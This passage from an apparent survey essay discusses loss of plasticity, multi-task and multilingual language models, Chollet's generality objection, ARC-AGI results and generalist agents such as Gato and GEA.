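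Dohare and colleagues then trained a network on CIFAR-100, adding five classes at a time and keeping all the earlier classes in the training data. At first, this network did better than one trained from scratch on the same classes. The advantage began to shrink after 40 classes, and with all 100 classes the incrementally trained network was 5 percent less accurate. Loss of plasticity can therefore occur even when old data remains in the training set.

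A simulated ant learning to walk on an unchanging floor improved for about three million time steps, and then its performance collapsed. Most of the units in its network had become dormant, as also happened in the shared UniZero model when it lost its skill at Seaquest.

The remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, *continual backpropagation*, resets units that contribute little. For each hidden unit the program keeps a running score

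u ← 0.99·u + 0.01·|h|·Σ|w_out|

where h is the unit's output and the sum covers the weights leading out of it. From time to time the program takes the unit with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit does not disturb what the network already computes. A new unit starts with a score of zero, so the program exempts it from resets for a while. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, this replaced about one of the 512 units in the last hidden layer every 200 updates. It removed the loss of plasticity there, and it performed best on the ImageNet sequence.

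Dohare and colleagues conclude that loss of plasticity is "not intrinsic to deep learning". They also say that gradient descent needs a continuing random component. Their ImageNet results support this second claim less strongly, because L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights and involves no random resets, still let the network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks.

### Replies about sudden change and scale

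*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) argues that sudden switches between tasks exaggerate the loss of plasticity. In one test, a network had to memorise random labels for handwritten digits, and each new task assigned new labels. Its accuracy on the training images fell from 100 percent to chance within 50 tasks. When Liu and Mou changed the labels gradually, in steps of 2 percent, its accuracy stayed close to 100 percent, with a minor decline late in the sequence.

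They also prove that, under certain assumptions about the shape of the loss, gradient descent can follow a good solution through a large change if each step is small enough. One of their ways to soften a switch between tasks is to gradually replace old examples with new ones, which is a form of mixing. This requires data from both tasks at once, which a robot moved to a new building may not have.

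Sudden switches cannot be the whole cause, because the ant on the unchanging floor also lost plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, found plasticity loss in language models too. They trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation, switching after every five billion tokens. After each cycle, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned. At first, training on the other languages helped most of the models learn Vietnamese, but later every model's ability to learn it began to decline.

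The number of language blocks before the decline was roughly

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269

for a model with P weights, not counting the ones that encode tokens. Doubling the size thus postpones the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a billion weights the formula predicts 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, though that extrapolates well beyond the largest model they tested.

The three smallest models also lost plasticity when all eight languages were mixed throughout training, but slowly. The model with 27 million weights was trained on 475 billion tokens before it learned Vietnamese worse than it had at the first test. That is about 17,600 tokens per weight, compared with the 7 to 20 that Marek and colleagues give for the most efficient use of computing power. Some developers do train small models that long, or longer, to keep running costs low.

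Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues call loss of plasticity a fundamental and extremely general property of neural network training. A 2024 paper that Hernandez-Garcia co-wrote called it "not intrinsic". The two statements are compatible if the first is about standard training and the second is about networks trained in other ways. The language-model experiments did not test continual backpropagation, but they give some reason to doubt it. Dormant units built up in some models, making up more than 95 percent of one layer. In the 12-million-weight model, however, they did not increase as learning got worse, so resetting them may not be enough.

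### Is learning in sequence a special case?

One reading of this evidence is that networks forget because they are trained on tasks one after another. The CIFAR-100 comparison strongly supports this, since the same network design could do all 20 tasks when it was trained on their data together. As Dohare and colleagues note, developers almost always train a network in a separate phase and then freeze its weights, so they can usually mix data from different tasks. DeepMind could have generated chess, shogi and Go games in any order, so forgetting did not force it to give AlphaZero a separate network for each game.

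The opposing view is that a learner in the world cannot choose the order of its experience. A household robot may have to work in a new kitchen, and people ask an assistant different questions after its training ends. Developers commonly respond by training a new network from scratch on all the data, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model. Animals can keep learning without starting again. Kirkpatrick and colleagues cite studies of mice in which learning a skill enlarges particular connections between brain cells, and the enlarged connections last for months while the animal learns other things.

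That is a serious objection to standard gradient descent, but a weaker one to neural networks in general. EWC, replay and continual backpropagation all improved results by changing the loss, the data or the update rule, and none of them requires a different kind of network. A learner that gets tasks one after another can also mix the data itself, by keeping some of its past experience or generating a substitute.

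Mixing largely prevents forgetting in language models that have spare capacity, but it doesn't add capacity to a network that has none left or stop the slow loss of plasticity seen with the mixed languages. Tasks trained together can also interfere with one another, as the Atari games did.

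## Language models: one training objective, many tasks

Developers now routinely train language models on a mixture of tasks, but researchers once trained a separate network for each task, much as DeepMind did with board games. One network translated, another judged whether a film review was favourable, and another answered questions about a passage. From about 2018, researchers commonly *pre-trained* a network on a large body of unlabelled text, then fine-tuned a separate copy for each task, so the copies started from the same weights but each became a specialist.

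OpenAI's GPT-2 did not use a separate copy for each task. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Alec Radford and colleagues called the systems of the time "narrow experts" and suggested that training on one task, with data from one domain, might be a major reason they generalised poorly. GPT-2 was not an isolated test of this hypothesis, because it also differed from earlier systems in its size and the amount of its training text.

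A network for one task estimates p(output | input), the probability of each output given the input. A network for several tasks has to estimate

p(output | input, task)

where the task plays the same role as t in the AND/OR unit. Radford and colleagues stated the task in ordinary words, as part of the text the network reads, so a new task needed no new input or output layer.

### How one predictor does several tasks

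GPT-2 learned only to predict the next token of a text. Such a model gives a probability to a whole text by multiplying its predictions:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The model generates text by picking a likely next token, adding it to the text and repeating.

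Suppose the training text often contains the sentence "The old bridge closed on Monday", followed equally often by each of three cues:

| Cue after the sentence | Continuation | Task |
|---|---|---|
| In French: | Le vieux pont a fermé lundi. | Translation |
| In short: | Bridge closed. | Summary |
| The day it closed was | Monday. | Answering a question |

At best, a model that ignored the cue would give "Le", "Bridge" and "Monday" a probability of one third each, for a loss of log 3, or about 1.10, on that token. Using the cue could bring that loss close to zero, so gradient descent on the prediction loss favours weights that use the cue to select the task, even though nobody has labelled any tasks.

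The same arithmetic suggests why GPT-2 was poor at some tasks. Learning to use a rare kind of cue lowers the average loss very little. Radford and colleagues had filtered out non-English pages, which left about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text. When translating into French, GPT-2 scored 5 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. It did better at answering questions about a passage, where it matched or beat three of four systems trained on more than 127,000 examples. To get a summary, the researchers added "TL;DR:" (too long; didn't read) after an article. The summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article, but leaving out the cue lowered the score by 6.4 points, so the model was using it.

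### T5 and the price of sharing

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) compared training one model on many tasks with training a separate model for each. Its model, Google's T5, takes text as input and produces text as output for every task. A prefix such as "translate English to German:" names the task, and for classification the model writes the label as a word. Every task can therefore use the same loss, and multi-task training only requires mixing the datasets.

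Mixing them well is harder, because the datasets differ so much in size. Raffel and colleagues drew examples of task m with probability

rₘ = min(eₘ, K) / Σ min(eᵢ, K)

where eₘ is the number of examples for that task and K is a cap. Take three tasks with 100,000, 500,000 and 40 million examples. Without a cap, the largest would supply 98.5 percent of the training data. With K at 500,000, the shares are about 9, 45 and 45 percent.

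No single value of the cap, K, suited every task. As K increased from about 65,000 to 2.1 million, the score for translation into French rose from 34.99 to 37.22, while the score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, fell from 69.95 to 65.10. Some apparent interference between tasks can therefore come from how much training each task gets.

The table compares four ways of training a model with 220 million weights. Higher is better, but each row has its own scale.

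| Task | Fine-tuned separately | Trained together | Together, then fine-tuned | Together without this task, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE (language understanding) | 83.28 | 81.42 | 83.11 | 81.98 |
| SuperGLUE (harder version) | 71.36 | 67.30 | 71.03 | 71.68 |
| Summarising news | 19.24 | 19.24 | 19.12 | 19.05 |
| Questions about a passage | 80.88 | 79.78 | 80.26 | 79.97 |
| English to German | 26.98 | 25.21 | 27.08 | 26.93 |
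| English to French | 39.82 | 36.30 | 39.80 | 39.79 |
| English to Romanian | 27.65 | 27.76 | 28.07 | 27.87 |

Joint training did worse than separate fine-tuning in five of the seven rows, even though Raffel and colleagues gave it an advantage by allowing a different point in the training run to be chosen for each task. Its scores therefore need not come from a single set of weights. However, the separately fine-tuned models had the advantage of more training steps. The joint run had 786,432 in all, whereas pre-training once and then fine-tuning seven copies took three times as many.

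Fine-tuning after joint training removed nearly all of the gap. The jointly trained network was still a good starting point, even for a task left out of the training mixture. But fine-tuning turns the network back into a specialist, so in 2019 the best results still came from using a separate copy for each task.

### Examples and instructions in the prompt

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Tom Brown and colleagues tested it by giving it prompts that contained a few solved examples followed by a new problem. The examples changed what the network computed without changing its weights, much as the coloured border did with the ImageNet classifier. But a person could write a GPT-3 prompt in a minute, without running gradient descent.

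On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3 percent right without examples and 71.2 percent with them. It added two-digit numbers perfectly but got only about 9 percent of five-digit sums right. On SuperGLUE it scored 71.8, against 89.0 for the best fine-tuned system of the time. On one SuperGLUE task, judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it did no better than guessing. One set of weights could attempt all these tasks, though specialized models were well ahead on some of them.

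Part of the trouble was that web text seldom looks like a test question. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Jason Wei and colleagues at Google rewrote about 60 datasets as instructions and fine-tuned a language model with 137 billion weights on them. They grouped the datasets by type of task, such as translation or reading comprehension. Before testing the model on one group, they left that whole group out of its instruction training, so a good score could not come from instruction practice on the same kind of task. The resulting model, FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets without any examples in the prompt. Adding more groups to the training improved results on the groups left out.

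Models with 8 billion weights or fewer got worse at the held-out tasks after the same training. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up a small model's capacity and left no room for learning to follow instructions in general. That explanation fits the difference between small and large models, but the experiment did not measure capacity directly. A year later, Hyung Won Chung and colleagues, also at Google, used far more tasks and reported gains in T5 models with as few as 80 million weights. The 8-billion threshold was therefore specific to the model and training tasks that Wei and colleagues used.

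### Languages that compete for capacity

Multilingual models make more precise measurement possible, because researchers can add languages one at a time and give each the same test. Alexis Conneau and colleagues did this in 2019 while developing XLM-R, a Facebook model for 100 languages. Going from 7 languages to 15 helped, especially for languages with little text, but adding more lowered scores. Average accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another was 71.8 percent for a model of 7 languages and 67.7 percent for one of 100. Researchers call this decline the *curse of multilinguality*. Widening the network brought a 30-language model up to the level of the 7-language one, which suggests that limited capacity was one cause.

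Data can be a cause as well, since a model trained for a fixed time on more languages sees less of each. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, separated the two effects using 774 training runs, with models of 10 million to 8 billion weights. They fitted the loss for each language with the formula

L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β

Here K is the number of languages, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens per language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, and the other letters are constants. The middle term is the loss due to limited size, and the last is the loss due to limited data. The fit gave φ = 0.11, so extra languages take up capacity. It also gave ψ = −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text of its own when the model also trains on others, because some of what the model learns from them carries over.

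A developer can add languages without making the model worse at the existing ones by holding both terms constant. If K grows by a factor r, N has to grow by r^(φ/α) and D by r^(ψ/β). Longpre and colleagues calculate that supporting four times as many languages requires 1.4 times as many weights and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32 percent less text per language.

Training compute is roughly proportional to weights times tokens, so it rises by a factor of 1.4 × 2.74, or about 3.8. Four separate models of the original size, each for a quarter of the languages, would take 4 times as much compute to train as the original model and have 4 times as many weights in total. On these figures, the languages compete for capacity, but a shared model still needs far fewer weights than separate ones. The formula assumes equal amounts of text for every language, which real collections rarely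 have.

Pairs of languages also vary widely around the average. Longpre and colleagues scored how much training on one language helped or harmed another in models with 2 billion weights, where zero means no effect. They measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest. Interference was common but milder between languages that shared a script, which averaged −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs that did not. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another, while Urdu and Pashto had significant negative scores with every other language. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, but it gained less from them than they did from it.

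*Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) extends this work to networks that, like ScaleZero, are divided into experts. It keeps the amount of text per language fixed as languages are added, so the original ones do not lose training data. Like the earlier work, it warns that good average quality does not guarantee good quality in every language.

Theory suggests that much of the competition is avoidable. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) studies *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent pieces of text. It proves that the capacity of the embedding space has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages to keep its structure intact, so going from 10 languages to 100 takes the same extra capacity as going from 100 to 1,000. The paper also reports a decline in practice, which depended on the data, the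 computing power and the test method. Like the universal approximation theorem, the proof does not guarantee that ordinary training will find a good arrangement.

### Is predicting the next token a single task?

One can object that a language model is itself a single-task network, because it has one loss and only predicts the next token. On this view, translation and summarization are just names people give to parts of its output.

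This correctly describes GPT-2's loss, but the same reasoning would make almost any network single-task. Any list of tasks can be written as one function F(i, x), and the Atari agent that learned 57 games also had one objective, to collect reward. Tasks can also be divided too finely. Someone could split chess into openings, middlegames and endgames and call AlphaZero's chess network a multi-task model. Researchers choose whatever unit suits their experiment. Raffel and colleagues treat all of GLUE, which combines tests of grammar, sentiment and paraphrase, as one task, and they count predicting missing words as another task in the mixture.

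"Single-task" is therefore informative only if we specify what counts as a task. To judge whether networks are narrow, we should count jobs that people want done and can test separately, where success at one does not guarantee success at another. GPT-2 did several such jobs with one set of weights, despite being trained on a single objective. This weakens Sublime's argument that the choice of objective restricts what a network can be used for.

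Language models get their breadth from their training data, not from the objective. The board-game model MAV also learned by predicting tokens, yet it can only play games. Web text happens to include translations, summaries, recipes and computer programs, so a model has to learn something about all of them to predict it well. Developers now usually supplement prediction with training on instructions, as in FLAN, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming.

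### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, accepts that a network can have many skills but denies that this amounts to general intelligence. He made this argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), and Erik Larson retells it in *The Fiction of Generalizable AI*, published by Mind Matters.

Chollet observes that developers can produce skill at any known task by supplying enough data or by building their own knowledge of the task into the system. A high score is therefore little evidence of how the system would handle a different task. A lookup table with an entry for every chess position would play chess perfectly but couldn't play draughts. Adding a thousand tables for other tasks would add a thousand skills, but the system still couldn't learn a new one. Chollet therefore defines intelligence by how efficiently a system turns experience into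 new skills, taking into account its prior knowledge.

A fair test therefore has to be new to the developers as well as to the system. The usual test on held-out examples is too weak, because a cat-and-dog classifier that handles new photographs of cats and dogs is still doing the task its makers planned for. Chollet calls this local generalisation. Broad generalisation means coping with a wide range of related tasks that nobody prepared for, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation, which Chollet attributes only to living things, means coping with new situations that share only abstract relations with earlier ones.

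This is a strong argument against inferring generality from a list of trained tasks, however long, including the 57 Atari games and the datasets in T5's mixture. FLAN's held-out task groups are a partial answer to it, though FLAN's makers knew those tasks well and its pre-training text may have contained similar ones.

### ARC-AGI in late 2026

Chollet devised the ARC-AGI tests to measure how efficiently a system learns new tasks. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, uses small games without instructions. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours and a set of permitted actions, and has to discover both the rules and the goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3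 Public*). The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number taken by people playing for the first time. A score of 100 percent means finishing every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

The best verified result on the non-public games was 0.51 percent in March and 7.78 percent in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 percent in its standard setup, in which the model carries forward only the notes it saves. With an adapter that also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests, the best score was 99.9 percent. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels.

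The next table adds the results that Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* in December. The September row gives both scores at the model's maximum effort.

| Model | Standard setup | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The gaps between the columns come from the software around the models. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar effect with the earlier GPT-5.6, which did much better when it could keep its reasoning between moves and condense a long history. A low score in the standard setup is therefore weak evidence of a limit in the weights.

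The best score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the annual competition rose from 24.03 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in 2026. Yi-Chia Chen won with the 2026 score, and four teams passed the 85 percent threshold for the grand prize. Larson's 2025 claim that progress toward real generalisation was "nil" no longer holds.

Some of these systems learn without changing their weights. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model. In each game, it tries short series of actions, records confirmed and rejected rules in files, and consults them later. It scored 75.56 percent on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard without training on the test games. This extends GPT-3's learning from the prompt over a whole game, and it is hard to describe as using a stored answer.

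High scores on ARC-AGI also don't prove generality. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch on ARC puzzles alone, including the worked examples in the test puzzles but not their hidden answers. It solved 44 percent of the first version's public test puzzles and 7 percent of the second's, though it can do nothing else. Faisal mentions another model trained from scratch, with 76 million weights, that reached 35.69 percent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. A narrow network can thus make progress on a test of general ability, which fits Chollet's own point that enough training data can produce skill without generality.

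The remaining dispute is largely about what to count as experience. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions within a game, and by that measure the best models now learn as efficiently as people. It does not count the text and practice a model has had beforehand, which far exceed what a person could get through in a lifetime. Chollet's definition includes that prior experience in the measure. Developers had also known the format of the games for months by September, even if the particular test games were new. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and no set of puzzle games covers "any skill". The organisers plan a fourth version for early 2027 to test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

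### Breadth added piece by piece

In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, grants that language models are far more general than earlier programs that predicted house prices or played one game. He credits this to the public web, which covers a great many topics. Once developers had used nearly all of it, he argues, they had to extend the models bit by bit. To improve a model's grasp of a niche in medicine or finance, they find or generate text about it, remove duplicates and poor material, and train on the result. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build simulated environments in which it can practise a narrow set of tasks.

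Ng points out that people generalise more widely after far less reading and less practice. He suggests that continuous learning or better ways of representing what they see may help them, along with mechanisms that nobody yet understands.

If a model's breadth depends on its training data, then much of its narrowness does too, and a model that cannot do a job may have lacked the relevant data. That supports the view that narrowness is a choice of training. But needing a new dataset for every new field is itself a limitation of the learner, because somebody must foresee each need and pay for the data. Ng's account allows for some generalisation beyond the data, and FLAN's results on held-out tasks and the ARC-AGI-3 scores are evidence of it. Neither shows how far this generalisation extends beyond text and puzzle games to work such as controlling a robot arm, for which the web has far fewer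 examples.

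## Gato: one set of weights for 604 tasks

Language models can do many tasks with one set of weights partly because every task has text as its input and output. Photographs, sound and the commands to a robot arm's motors each have a different format. A *generalist*, a model whose tasks span such domains, therefore needs a way to handle all their formats in one network.

### MultiModel: separate encoders around a shared network

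Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues at Google built an early generalist called MultiModel (*One Model To Learn Them All*, 2017). They trained it on eight tasks at once: classifying ImageNet photographs, writing captions, recognising speech, parsing sentences (working out their grammatical structure), and translating between English and German and between English and French, in both directions.

MultiModel has four small sub-networks, for text, images, audio and category labels, that convert data into or out of a common internal format. A large central network does most of the computing for every task. All four translation tasks use the same text sub-network. A command token such as "To-English" or "To-Parse-Tree" starts each output and selects the task, as t does in the AND/OR unit.

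Kaiser and colleagues also trained the same design on single tasks. The table gives the share of output tokens each version got right.

| Task | Trained on all eight | Trained alone |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs | 66% | 67% |
| English to German | 72% | 71% |
| Speech | 41% | 23% |
| Parsing | 98% | 97% |

Joint training made almost no difference to the tasks with large datasets and helped those with less data. The share of sentences parsed without error rose from 11.7 percent to 12.7 percent when the network also learned ImageNet, and to 14.5 percent with all eight tasks. However, the joint version of MultiModel had 240 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, compared with 60 in the single-task versions, so extra capacity may explain part of the gain.

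The researchers also tested whether parts designed for one domain hurt performance in another. Removing the network's attention layers, which came from translation research, lowered its English-to-French accuracy from 76 to 72 percent. Its ImageNet accuracy stayed at 67 percent, so the layers had not harmed a task that didn't need them.

MultiModel performed well below the best specialist models of 2017. Its top five guesses included the correct label for 86 percent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 95 percent for the best system. On English-to-German translation, it scored 21.2, compared with 26.0 for the best system. Kaiser and colleagues had done little tuning and expected more tuning to narrow the gap.

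### How Gato turns everything into tokens

DeepMind's Gato, which Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) presented in *A Generalist Agent*, extended the idea from eight tasks to 604, including video games and a real robot arm. Gato is a transformer, and it treats all its data as one long sequence of tokens:

- Text becomes pieces of words, numbered from 0 to 31,999.
- Images become patches of 16 × 16 pixels, in reading order. A small sub-network turns each patch into a list of numbers.
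- Button presses become whole numbers from 0 to 1,023.
- Continuous values, such as joint angles and torques (the turning forces at a robot's joints), are squeezed into the range from −1 to 1 and sorted into 1,024 equal bins, numbered from 32,000 to 33,023.

A torque of 0.5, for example, lies three quarters of the way from −1 to 1, so it falls into bin 768 and becomes token 32,768. Numbers below 1,024 can stand for either a button or a piece of a word, and only the surrounding tokens show which.

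For a game or a robot, the sequence lists what the agent observes at one moment, then a separator, the action and the next observation. To act, Gato predicts the action's tokens one at a time. Ordinary software turns the tokens back into a button press or a set of torques, carries out the action and adds the new observation to the sequence.

Gato learns by predicting the next token, as GPT-2 does, but its loss skips some of the tokens:

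L = −Σ mₗ · log p(sₗ | s₁, …, sₗ₋₁)

Here sₗ is the token at position l. The *mask* mₗ is 1 if that token is text or part of an action and 0 if it is an image patch or another observation. Suppose a robot's sequence contains 128 image patches followed by two action tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. The patches add nothing to the loss, which is −log 0.5 − log 0.8, or about 0.92. Gato uses the images to choose its actions but is not trained to predict the next image.

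Gato's output layer is as fixed as the ones Sublime criticises, but the tokens it can produce cover sentences, joystick movements and motor commands.

Gato has 1.2 billion weights. Reed and colleagues kept it that small so it could control a real robot without delays. Games and robot control made up about 85 percent of its training sequences, and plain text made up less than 7 percent.

### Demonstrations as prompts

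Two tasks can look the same at the start. If a robot arm faces three blocks, the scene doesn't show which one should go on top, so Gato needs another input that identifies the task. Reed and colleagues gave it an example, much as people prompt GPT-3. In training, they began a quarter of the sequences with part of another episode in which the same agent did the same task. Half of these prompts came from the end of the episode, which showed the goal. In tests, they prompted Gato with the start of a successful demonstration.

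Gato could attend to only 1,024 tokens at a time. The stacking robot has two cameras with 128 × 128 pixels each, which makes 64 patches per camera and 128 per moment. Fewer than eight moments fit, and at 20 moments per second that is less than 0.4 seconds of a 20-second episode. (At test time, the researchers added a form of memory that reaches somewhat further back.)

Such a short prompt can identify a familiar task but can hold little information about a new one. In early tests on new environments, prompting Gato with a demonstration made no significant difference.

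### What "one model" means

Reed and colleagues distinguish "one single multi-task network architecture" from "one single neural network with the same weights for all tasks". DQN and MuZero fit only the first description. The shared Atari networks, such as IMPALA with PopArt, also fit the second, but within one domain. Gato uses one set of weights for all its domains.

Gato's 604 tasks consist of 596 control tasks and eight collections of text and images. Of the control tasks, 254 are levels of DeepMind Lab, with the same first-person camera, and 110 belong to variants of one set of simulated control problems. The number of substantially different tasks is therefore much smaller than 604, though they still include captioning a photograph and stacking blocks, which clearly require different skills.

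### Results on trained tasks

Most of Gato's training data for control came from specialist agents, each trained on its own task by reinforcement learning. Reed and colleagues scored Gato on a scale where random behaviour gets 0 percent and the specialist gets 100. Gato exceeded 50 percent on more than 450 of the 604 tasks.

Gato matched or beat the average human in 23 Atari games, and more than doubled the human score in 11 of them. The researchers then trained a network of the same design and size on 51 Atari games alone, and it beat the average human in 44. In the other seven, the agents that supplied the training data were below human level. The architecture could therefore reach human level in every game where its training examples did, and something about learning the other tasks lowered Gato's scores.

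That something could be capacity, since the same weights had to serve hundreds of other tasks, or practice, since those 51 games supplied only 9.5 percent of Gato's training sequences. The comparison doesn't separate the two. Reed and colleagues expected a larger model to do better, and they had some evidence. They trained three versions, with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion weights, and the larger ones consistently scored higher after the same amount of training.

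Results elsewhere were uneven. On Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, Gato scored above 50 percent of the expert level in 44 of 45 tasks but above 90 percent in only three. On the hardest level of BabyAI, where an agent follows written instructions in a grid, Gato succeeded 75 percent of the time, compared with 77 and 90 percent for two networks trained only on that level.

Using a real robot arm, Gato stacked blocks whose shapes were missing from its training data about as well as a network trained only for stacking. It succeeded in 50.5 percent of attempts on one set of shapes, compared with 39.3 percent for that network, and the difference was less than two percentage points on two other sets. Gato was much weaker at conversation, and Reed and colleagues describe its replies as often superficial or factually wrong.

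### Tasks kept out of training

To test whether broad training helps a model learn new tasks, Reed and colleagues removed four tasks from the training data, then fine-tuned the model on a limited number of demonstrations of each. They compared four starting points for the 364-million-weight version: weights pretrained on all the remaining data, on data from the same domain only, or on text and images only, and random weights.

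| Held-out task | What helped |
|---|---|
| Cartpole (swinging up a pole on a moving cart) | All data was best, then same-domain data. Text and images brought no benefit. |
| Assembly (a Meta-World task) | All data was best by a small margin. Text and images did harm. |
| Gathering apples in DeepMind Lab | Same-domain data was enough for a near-perfect score. Text and images also helped. |
| Boxing on Atari | Nothing helped. Random weights seemed to do better than any earlier training. |

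The apples task uses fairly natural-looking pictures, which may be why captioned photographs helped there. Boxing looks unlike anything else in the data, and Reed and colleagues suspect this prevented transfer. The lack of transfer is consistent with the earlier difficulty of sharing weights between Atari games.

In all of Gato's stacking data, the robot put the red block on the blue one. To test a new goal, the researchers recorded 500 demonstrations of putting blue on green (2 hours and 45 minutes in total) and fine-tuned Gato on them. Gato succeeded in 60 percent of attempts. A network trained from scratch on the same task succeeded in 0.5 percent (1 of 200). That network usually moved towards the blue block and sometimes placed it on the green one, but almost never built a stable stack.

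Earlier training helped a lot here, but it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from breadth. Gato had already learned from about 15,700 real and 387,000 simulated stacking episodes, and also got some simulated examples of the new task. A model trained only on the stacking data might have adapted just as well. The cartpole result is better evidence for breadth, because there the researchers did compare training on all the data with training on same-domain data.

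### How much did Gato prove?

Gato learned by imitation. DeepMind first trained a specialist for nearly every control task, recorded its play and kept the better episodes, so Gato depended on hundreds of narrow models. This dependence is a good reason not to call Gato an efficient learner, but it doesn't affect whether one set of weights can hold many skills, because the source of the examples doesn't change what the finished network does. An imitator can also outperform its teacher. After fine-tuning on 100 to 1,000 episodes, Gato stacked blocks better than the agent that had supplied its demonstrations.

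The need for fine-tuning is a more serious limitation. An agent that needs new demonstrations and new weights for each new task has a fixed list of skills, however long, which is Chollet's criticism of such systems. Fine-tuning also produces a separate copy of the model for each new task, and Reed and colleagues did not test how many of the original skills each copy kept.

Critics also called Gato mediocre at many things, and half of the expert score is indeed a low bar. The Atari comparison supports them, since the same architecture did much better with fewer domains to learn. Still, Gato is not a single-task model, because it can do several hundred games and tasks, even if only at a mediocre level. Its scores show that sharing weights across tasks lowered performance in a network of that size under that training.

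Nando de Freitas, the Gato paper's last author, drew a much stronger conclusion, writing on Twitter in May 2022, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He then listed what remained: making models bigger, safer, faster and more efficient, with better memory, more kinds of data and more inventive ways of collecting it. Several of these are open research problems, so his position was less simple than the slogan.

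Marcus replied in an essay, *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, that larger models had not solved the old problems of reliability and understanding. He pointed to Gato's three captions for a photograph of a baseball pitcher. One was accurate, and the other two added players who were not in the picture. LeCun took a position between the two, writing that scale was necessary but not sufficient and that the field still lacked some basic concepts.

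The Gato experiments could not settle this. They measured a trend across three model sizes, up to 1.2 billion weights, on tasks the models had trained on. That trend does not show how model size affects learning new tasks from a prompt, which Gato could barely do.

### Adding trial and error

Two later projects trained generalist agents differently. The Generalist Embodied Agent (GEA), from Apple and Georgia Tech, controls robot arms, navigates, plays video games and operates Android apps. To build it, Szot, Mazoure and colleagues started from a model already trained on text and images instead of from random weights, and fine-tuned it on 2.2 million successful episodes (*From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents*, 2024).

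GEA also encodes movements more compactly than Gato. Gato gives every continuous number its own token, while GEA learns to describe a whole movement with two. The first token represents the closest of 512 typical movements, and the second represents the closest of 512 corrections to it. In one dimension, for example, if the intended value is 0.37 and the nearest typical value is 0.40, the second token would represent a correction of about −0.03. Two tokens can express 512 × 512, or about 262,000, different movements. The same code works for all the robots because the program pads short lists of motor commands to the length of the longest and cuts off the extra numbers afterwards.

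A model trained only by imitation rarely sees how to recover from a mistake, because the expert seldom makes one in a successful demonstration. Szot and colleagues therefore went on to train GEA by reinforcement learning in three of its domains, using PopArt to balance their rewards. Throughout this stage they kept training it on the demonstrations from every domain, at a tenth of the weight, which works as a form of replay.

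The finished model picked up objects in unfamiliar simulated rooms 83 percent of the time, more often than a policy that had access to the simulator's exact internal data. On CALVIN, a test of robot manipulation, it reached 90 percent with new instructions and backgrounds, close to the best specialist. On the Procgen benchmark's video games, it got 44 percent of the expert score, almost 20 points more than earlier specialist models.

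Szot and colleagues found that imitation training on all the domains together worked better than training on each domain's data alone. Their agent, GEA, also outperformed Gato in many settings, but it differed from Gato in its starting weights, its movement code and its use of reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from the comparison which change mattered most.

SEAgent, which Zeyi Sun and colleagues presented in 2025, learns to operate computer programs by trying things out in them. The researchers first trained a specialist for each of five test programs, then trained a single model on the specialists' successful attempts and trained that model further. The resulting agent did better than one trained by reinforcement learning on all five programs at once, and better overall than the specialists did on their own programs. It completed 34.5 percent of its tasks, compared with 11.3 percent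 for the model the researchers had started from.

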